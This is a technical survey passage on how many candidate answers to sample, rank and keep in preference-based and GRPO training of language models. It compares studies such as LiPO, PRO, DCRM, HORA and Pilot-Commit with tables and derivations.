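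Liu and colleagues varied the list size in their LiPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, sampling all the candidates from the starting model. Most losses gave better results with lists than with pairs, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists grew. This may be because longer lists contain more answers of nearly equal quality, and LiPO-λ gives little weight to the order of such answers, while all-pairs DPO and Plackett-Luce still train the model to rank them.

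Song and colleagues extended PRO's rankings from two answers to five in four ways. Each began with the dataset's two replies and added up to three more:

- answers from Alpaca only
- answers from ChatGPT only
- one answer each from Curie (an older OpenAI model), Alpaca and ChatGPT, in ascending order of quality
- additions in an order unrelated to quality

Longer rankings generally gave a higher reward, but the gain depended heavily on which model wrote the added answers. The first Alpaca answer helped and further ones added little, whereas each additional ChatGPT answer raised the reward further. Adding one answer from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie's answers scored lower on average (48.7 against 52.7 on the reward scale). With answers from all three models, PRO came close to its result with three ChatGPT answers. Song and colleagues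 conclude that variety helps, including variety among the bad answers.

Much of the gain from ChatGPT, however, has little to do with ranking. Adding one ChatGPT answer raised PRO's reward by 12.6 points, but it raised the reward from plain fine-tuning on the best answer by 15. The new answer was often the best in the pool, so both methods had a better example to imitate. PRO also gives its fine-tuning loss more weight in longer rankings. The experiment therefore changed the length of the ranking, the quality of the best answer and the balance between the ranking and fine-tuning losses at once.

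### Keeping two answers from a large pool

A developer can also sample many answers and train on only two of them. The usual choice is the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how this choice works as the pool grows. They sampled answers to the UltraFeedback prompts from four models, scored them with a reward model and trained each model with DPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which won 23.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before training, the length-corrected win rates were:

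| Answers sampled | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Win rate | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five raised the win rate by 13 points. Going from five to 20 added less than 2 points, and the results got worse beyond 20. The other three models didn't improve steadily either.

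To find out which answers were at fault, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and worked out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They picked the highest and lowest answers and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs, and the team trained each of the four models on every one. They then repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama with 400 samples:

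| Preferred answer | Lowest rejected | μ − 2σ rejected | μ − σ rejected | μ rejected | μ + σ rejected | μ + 2σ rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% | – |

The model learned least from pairs of two good answers. When the highest-scoring answer was paired with one near μ + 2σ, the training loss hardly fell. The lowest-scoring answer was also a poor choice for the rejected answer, and replacing it with one near μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. A rejected answer of average quality did almost as well when the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one, although Xiao and colleagues call μ − 2σ crucial. For this model, it is safer to conclude that the rejected answer should be clearly worse than the preferred one but not the worst of hundreds.

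Extreme pairs may fail because the worst of several hundred answers has some glaring fault, such as breaking off or repeating itself, that the model can learn to avoid without getting any better at ordinary answers. This seems likelier than the paper's explanation, which is that a very large reward gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves the model little to learn from. The DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores. It depends only on which answer is better and how far the policy's log ratios have moved, so a large reward gap can matter only through the text of the two answers. The training loss also fell lowest on the extreme pairs, which fits the idea of an easily learned fault. So does the sharp difference between the lowest answer of 60 and answers near μ − 2σ. If scores were normal, the lowest of 60 should lie only about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, but real scores probably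 have a longer lower tail.

The μ − 2σ rule is unusable in a small pool. No answer in a pool of five can lie more than two standard deviations below the pool's mean, and D in the running example is only 1.5 below. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random answers and preferring the highest-scoring of all n, which is simpler. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though for normally distributed scores it averages about μ − 1.2σ. The difference should matter little, since μ − σ also worked well.

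With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 100, and only Llama Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, the gains levelled off. The gains were also small for the amount of extra sampling. The best DPO model that Xiao and colleagues trained with the highest-scoring of 400 answers reached 49.1%, while the SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO on the same starting model with five answers. Changing the loss therefore improved the result more than sampling 80 times as many answers did. SimPO had the same problem with extremes, though, and reached only 44.6% when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 400 answers.

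Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, choose the pair by how much the two answers differ in ways that don't matter. Two answers can differ in quality, but also in length, tone and layout, and the model learns from all of these differences. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the difference in quality by the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

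Here σ is the logistic function, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p is the difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. In the running example, p is 10 both for A and D and for A and C. Suppose turning A into D takes 90 edits and turning A into C takes 40. DCRM is then 0.00188 for A and D and 0.00194 for A and C, so the method would train on A and C even though their gap in preference score is half that of A and D.

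Huang and Goyal sampled five answers per prompt from each model and compared training on the pair with the highest DCRM to training on the usual pair of best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, choosing by DCRM raised the length-corrected win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 22.8% to 24.8% and that of Gemma 2B from 27.0% to 28.1%. Llama 2 7B stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because its answers were so alike that any pair was close. The reward gap is still essential, since picking the two most similar answers regardless of quality gave Llama 2 only 14.8%, little better than its 12.6% before training.

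Another way to use a large pool is to change the rejected answer as training goes on. In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare the best answer with one other at each step. They draw the other answer from the pool with probability proportional to e^(γr), where r is its preference score. They raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so early comparisons are mostly easy and later ones hard. In the running example, A would be compared with D 82% of the time at the start and with B 59% of the time at the end. Training with this method, called hard preference sampling, took 64 hours, about the same as DPO on pairs (63) and much less than the Plackett-Luce loss (168).

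Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dialogues with pools of 5, 20, 50 and 100 answers. Text quality barely changed between 5 answers and 100, with BLEU going from 0.229 to 0.232 and a separate reward model's score from 0.431 to 0.430. Each measure used the best of five sampled outputs, which may have hidden some differences. But the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected replies grew from 0.6 to 2.7, compared with a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 for DPO.

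The wider gap measures how the model scores fixed replies. Zou and colleagues take it as a sign that the model will write fewer harmful answers, but earlier experiments with DPO showed that such gaps can widen while the model's writing gets worse. The loss may also produce the gap by design. One form of their derivation multiplies the rejected answer's term by the number of other answers in the pool. If the experiments kept that factor, it would act as a margin of log 4 (1.4) with five answers and log 99 (4.6) with 100.

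### Why the results disagree

The studies changed different things when they enlarged the pool:

| Study | Answers in the full pool | Kept for a training step | Pairs compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | 2 to 5 | All | 1 to 10 |
| Liu and colleagues, main test | 8 | All | 28 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 28 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2 to 400 | 2 | 1 |
| Zou and colleagues | 5 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
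| Huang and Goyal | 5 per model | 2 | 1 |

The source of the answers explains some of the disagreement. When one model writes all the candidates, drawing more samples only reaches further into the tails of the same distribution. If its answers are nearly identical, their quality varies little, so even one that is two standard deviations above the mean is only slightly better than average. Adding an answer from a stronger model can immediately improve the best candidate, as ChatGPT's answers did for PRO.

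Mixed pools carry their own risk because different models write in different styles. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 on pairs in which Gemma 2 9B's answer always counted as better than Mistral 7B's. Llama began to use more emoji, as Gemma does, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Using a reward model to choose the winner of each pair avoided this drop. When they picked each pair from ten answers, five from each model, Llama 3.2 reached a win rate of 24.5% with pairs selected by DCRM, compared with 21.7% with pairs selected for the largest reward gap.

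Errors in the preference scores also reduce the benefit of ranking more candidates. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's score and its true quality, and let m_n be the expected quality of the best of n answers, in standard deviations above the mean. If score and quality are jointly normal, the top-scoring answer has an expected quality of ρ × m_n. With ρ = 0.7, the top-scoring of 32 answers is expected to be 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of eight under a perfect scorer.

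The middle of the ranking suffers more. Two answers whose scores differ by d standard deviations are really in that order with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\rho\, d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

At the average gap between neighbours and ρ = 0.7, this comes to 68% in a pool of four, 61% in a pool of eight and 54% in a pool of 32. Most of what a long ranking adds is therefore close to guesswork, although the top and bottom answers are nearly always in the right order. A loss that fits the whole order will also fit many mistakes when the pool is large. In the test of robust Plackett-Luce training, four candidates did no better than two until the loss allowed for wrong rankings.

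Normally distributed errors in a reward model's scores reduce the benefit of extra samples but never reverse it. A systematic error, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly, can reverse it, because a search through hundreds of answers is more likely to turn up ones that the model overrates.

### Choosing a size

These results suggest starting with five to eight sampled answers per prompt and going further only if a test supports it. A developer could proceed as follows:

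1. Test the scorer. Sample eight answers to a few hundred prompts, and have people or a stronger judge compare some neighbours in the ranking and some answers from opposite ends. If the scorer is barely better than chance on neighbours, leave those pairs out or use a loss that gives them little weight.
2. Measure the gain from sampling. Pick the best of two, four and eight with the scorer, and rate the winners with a second scorer that played no part in the choice. If the ratings stop rising after four, a better scorer or a second source of answers will probably help more than a larger pool.
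3. Decide what to keep. For a loss on one pair, prefer the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest of five random ones. For a ranking loss, start with four answers that include the best and some from the middle.
4. Train at two sizes, for example four answers and eight. Retune β for each, and keep the number of updates and the weight of any fine-tuning loss the same. If the larger pool also has a better best answer, add a run that only fine-tunes on that answer, to see how much of the gain comes from ranking.
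5. Compare the answers the models write, with a judge other than the training scorer and a correction for length. Keep the larger size only if its lead exceeds the variation between repeat runs and justifies the extra hours of sampling and training.

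## Dividing a fixed sampling budget among prompts

When a model generates new answers throughout training, a fixed sampling budget means that more answers per prompt leave room for fewer prompts. With a budget of 128 answers per training step, a developer could sample four answers to each of 32 prompts, or 32 answers to each of four prompts. The first option covers more problems, but a group of 32 answers to the same prompt is more likely to contain both right and wrong ones. GRPO needs that mix because it scores each answer relative to its group.

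### Groups with no signal

Suppose that a checker marks answers right or wrong, and that the model solves a problem with probability p. The G answers in a group are independent samples, so the chance that they are all right is p^G and the chance that they are all wrong is (1 − p)^G. In both cases the group gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the chance of a wasted group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
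| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Training sets mix problems of all these kinds. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3 1.7B to each of about 38,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, all eight were wrong on 34% of the problems and all eight were right on 17%. During training on randomly chosen problems, the share of wasted groups was 62% with four answers per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Going from four answers to 32 only halved the waste, because most of the waste came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved.

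Larger groups are wasted less often, but the same budget allows fewer of them. With 128 answers and p = 0.1, an average of 11 of the 32 groups of four are useful, compared with 3.9 of the four groups of 32. At p = 0.01, the averages are 1.3 and 1.1. Smaller groups therefore always give more useful groups in total, though the difference is slight on very hard problems.

### Are two answers enough?

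*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that in the paper *It Takes Two*, GRPO performed as well with two answers per prompt as with 16. The guide attributes this to GRPO learning mainly from the contrast between good and bad answers, which a pair with one of each already provides. It says pairs work best when the model solves 30% to 70% of its problems, since both answers to a hard problem usually fail. The guide also estimates that using pairs makes training about four times faster, given that generating answers takes 60% of the time. But cutting generation time to an eighth would make training only 2.1 times faster, unless the updates also took less time.

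The link between groups and pairs is exact when rewards are only right or wrong. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives it for GRPO without clipping. With m right answers and n wrong ones, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(mn)/G, so each right answer has an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). The update for the group is then

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\left(\bar{d}^{+} - \bar{d}^{-}\right)$$

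where d̄⁺ is the average of ∇ log π over the right answers and d̄⁻ the average over the wrong ones. This is a weighted average over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. DPO's gradient is built from the same pairs, with weights that depend on how the model currently ranks them.

The factor in front of the formula also depends on group size. In groups of two, it is 1/2 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise, so it averages p(1 − p). In very large groups, it approaches √(p(1 − p)). With groups of two, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time therefore gets 36% as much weight as one it solves half the time. With very large groups, it gets 60% as much. For a problem solved 1% of the time, the figures are 4% and 20%. A model trained with pairs could thus learn as much from problems of medium difficulty as one trained with larger groups, but less from hard ones.

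### Experiments on group size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per problem. For the same number of problems, groups of 32 gave the fewest errors on held-out problems, but this comparison favors large groups because groups of 32 used eight times as many answers per problem as groups of four. For the same amount of computation, small groups were better at first, and large ones overtook them as the budget grew. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between less noisy updates and the computation needed for the extra answers.

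Qu and colleagues tried groups of 2 to 32 answers on the Countdown puzzle. Both versions of LPO stayed competitive with GRPO at every size, and their advantage was largest in small groups. The reverse-KL version was better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, and the forward-KL version was better at solving it at least once in 64 attempts. These results compare methods at each size, so they give little guidance on which size to choose.

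Koyluoglu's experiments tested that choice more directly by fixing the number of answers per step and varying how they were divided among problems. With randomly chosen problems, the largest groups gave the best accuracy at budgets of 32, 64 and 128 answers per step, but the differences were small. At 128 answers, accuracy on held-out problems was 40.9% with groups of four and 41.6% with groups of 32, compared with 37.5% before training.

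### Choosing where to sample more

Every prompt need not get the same number of answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, propose a method called HORA, which works in four steps:

1. Sample a few answers to every prompt in the batch and count how many are right.
2. Estimate the model's chance of success on each prompt. HORA treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, so after c right answers out of n, the estimated chance that the next one is right is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt with no right answers so far still has some chance.
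3. Assign the remaining answers one at a time, each to the prompt where it adds most to the chance of getting at least one right answer among the extra ones.
4. Generate the extra answers, combine them with the first few, and compute advantages as usual.

The value of an extra answer in step 3 is the chance that it is right and all the extra answers before it are wrong. With a = c + 1 and b = n − c + 1, the first extra answer is worth a/(a + b), and each later value follows from the one before:

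$$M_{\ell+1} = M_\ell \times \frac{b + \ell}{a + b + \ell + 1}$$

Here M_ℓ is the value of an extra answer when the prompt already has ℓ of them. Suppose that a batch has three prompts, a budget of 24 answers, and four answers to each prompt so far. The model got none right on the first prompt, two on the second and four on the third:

| Extra answer | None of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
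| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Second | 0.119 | 0.214 | 0.119 |
| Third | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Fourth | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| Fifth | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Sixth | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Seventh | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

HORA allocates the remaining twelve answers by taking the twelve largest values in the table, which gives six more answers to the first prompt, four to the second and two to the third. The final groups have 10, 8 and 6 answers. Because the values decrease down every column, taking the largest remaining value each time gives the highest possible total. The estimated chance of finding a right answer to the first prompt is 55%, compared with 44% if each prompt had received four more answers.

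HORA's goal doesn't quite match what GRPO needs, which is a contrast between right and wrong answers. In the table, HORA places the highest value on one more answer to the prompt that the model has already solved four times, where only a wrong answer would create that contrast. In practice, the mismatch has a modest effect. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B, prompts with eight right answers out of eight made up 51% of the batch but received 12% of the extra answers, while prompts with none right made up 15% and received 58%. On average, each of these hard prompts got 104 extra answers and ended up with 3.6 right ones.

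Wang and colleagues compared HORA with GRPO at an average of 32 answers per prompt. With a single attempt per problem, the trained models were about equally accurate, except that HORA's 7B model did better, scoring 73.9% on MATH-500 against 70.8% for GRPO's. HORA's advantage was clearer with many attempts. On AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 problems, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts was 70.0% with HORA and 63.3% with GRPO for the 3B model, and 73.3% and 66.7% for the 7B model. Each of these differences is only two problems.

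Compared with HORA, giving all the extra answers to prompts with no correct answers so far lowered the 3B model's AIME result to 56.7% and reduced its single-attempt accuracy on all four benchmarks. HORA needs a reasonably large budget. With an average of 16 answers per prompt, eight of them used in the first step, it did no better than GRPO on AIME with 1,024 attempts.

### Three other allocation rules

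Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, drop unpromising prompts altogether. Their method, Pilot-Commit, samples a few answers to three times as many prompts as it will train on. It keeps the prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75% and uses the rest of the budget to sample more answers to them. This range favours hard prompts because the model is likely to start solving them as it improves. The method permanently removes prompts from the dataset if their first answers are all correct.

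In one step that trains on 128 prompts with 64 answers each, GRPO generates 8,192 answers and Pilot-Commit generates 12,288. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that generates full groups for extra prompts and then discards the ones with no training signal, generates 24,576. Pilot-Commit still generates fewer answers overall than GRPO because it needs fewer steps. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it reached 57% average accuracy after 2.15 million answers, while GRPO needed 4.10 million. At the reported time per step, that works out to roughly 15 hours for Pilot-Commit and 34 for GRPO.

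*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll-GRPO, which chooses the prompt for each answer after seeing all the results so far. The method estimates success rates as HORA does, but also plans ahead. Before training, a program works backwards from the end of the budget and stores the best next prompt for every possible record of right and wrong answers. This is practical only for small batches, because the number of possible records grows from about 735,000 for four prompts and 16 answers to over two trillion for eight prompts and 32 answers.

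Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six goals for this planner on 14 combinations of model and dataset. The one they adopted maximizes the variation in rewards for the prompt whose rewards vary least, and it raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 61.6%. Aiming for at least one right answer on as many prompts as possible, which is close to HORA's goal, gave 60.3%. They chose between the goals by test accuracy, so the reported accuracy of the best one may be slightly too high. Gains were larger on datasets with a wider range of difficulty.

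*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rollout-GDRO, which sets the budget by level of difficulty instead of prompt by prompt. The method sorts prompts into bins by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. It then learns by trial and error how many answers to sample per prompt in each bin, with the average fixed at four. The rationale is that the noise in a prompt's update is about v/n, where n is the number of answers and v depends on the bin. For a fixed average n, the total noise is smallest when n is proportional to √v. If half the prompts have nine times the v of the others, they should get six answers each and the others two.

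| Method | Answers per step, compared with GRPO | Reported benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HORA | The same | 3 to 13 points more of AIME 2025 solved within 1,024 attempts |
| Pilot-Commit, 64 or 128 per prompt | 1.5 times as many | GRPO needs 1.5 to 1.9 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy |
| Pilot-Commit, 16 per prompt | Twice as many | GRPO needs 1.0 to 1.4 times as many |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | The same | 4.2 points higher accuracy on average |
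| Rollout-GDRO | The same | 5 to 6 points more problems solved within eight attempts |

In a separate test, Panaganti and colleagues kept every group at four answers and gave more weight to the updates from hard bins. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 5 to 7 points, about as much as with Rollout-GDRO. Part of the gain from adaptive sampling may therefore come from giving hard problems more weight rather than from making updates less noisy.

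### Prompts per step and learning rate

Koyluoglu's November 2026 paper shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Its method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), picks prompts before generating anything. It sorts them into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, and keeps an estimate of how much the rewards in each bin currently vary. To fill each place in the batch, TSC draws a random value from the range of plausible values for each bin's variation and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. The range is wide for bins it hasn't tried for a while, so it returns to them occasionally.

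Koyluoglu compared TSC with random choice in ten configurations, with two runs at every setting and the learning rate tuned separately for each method. These are seven of them:

| Prompts × answers per prompt | Random choice | TSC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 |
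| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | +0.87 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | +0.80 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 |

Based on the reported uncertainty, a single difference is uncertain by about 0.8 points, so only the two largest gains are clear. Still, a developer would conclude that TSC doesn't help after testing only 4 × 16, but that it helps a great deal after testing only 32 × 4. TSC does best with many prompts and small groups, probably because it picks prompts on which four answers are usually enough to give a contrast.

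More surprisingly, the share of wasted groups that TSC removed did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. It removed 96% of them at 4 × 32 and gained 0.9 points, but removed only 57% at 32 × 4 and gained 2.1 points. The variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain much better. Variety may not be the cause, though, because increasing it directly improved accuracy much less than this pattern suggests.

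The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the configurations where Koyluoglu ran both methods at a rate of 0.00001, TSC led by an average of 0.26 points. At 0.00002, it led by 1.31. With each method at its own best rate, TSC led by an average of 0.64 points across all ten configurations. As far as Koyluoglu can tell, earlier papers on choosing prompts, including those on HORA and Pilot-Commit, each report a single learning rate and a fixed number of prompts per step. A badly chosen rate can lower accuracy by more than TSC raised it in any configuration. At 4 × 4, doubling the rate from 0.00001 cut the accuracy of random choice from 40.95% to 36.89%, below the untrained model's 37.54%.
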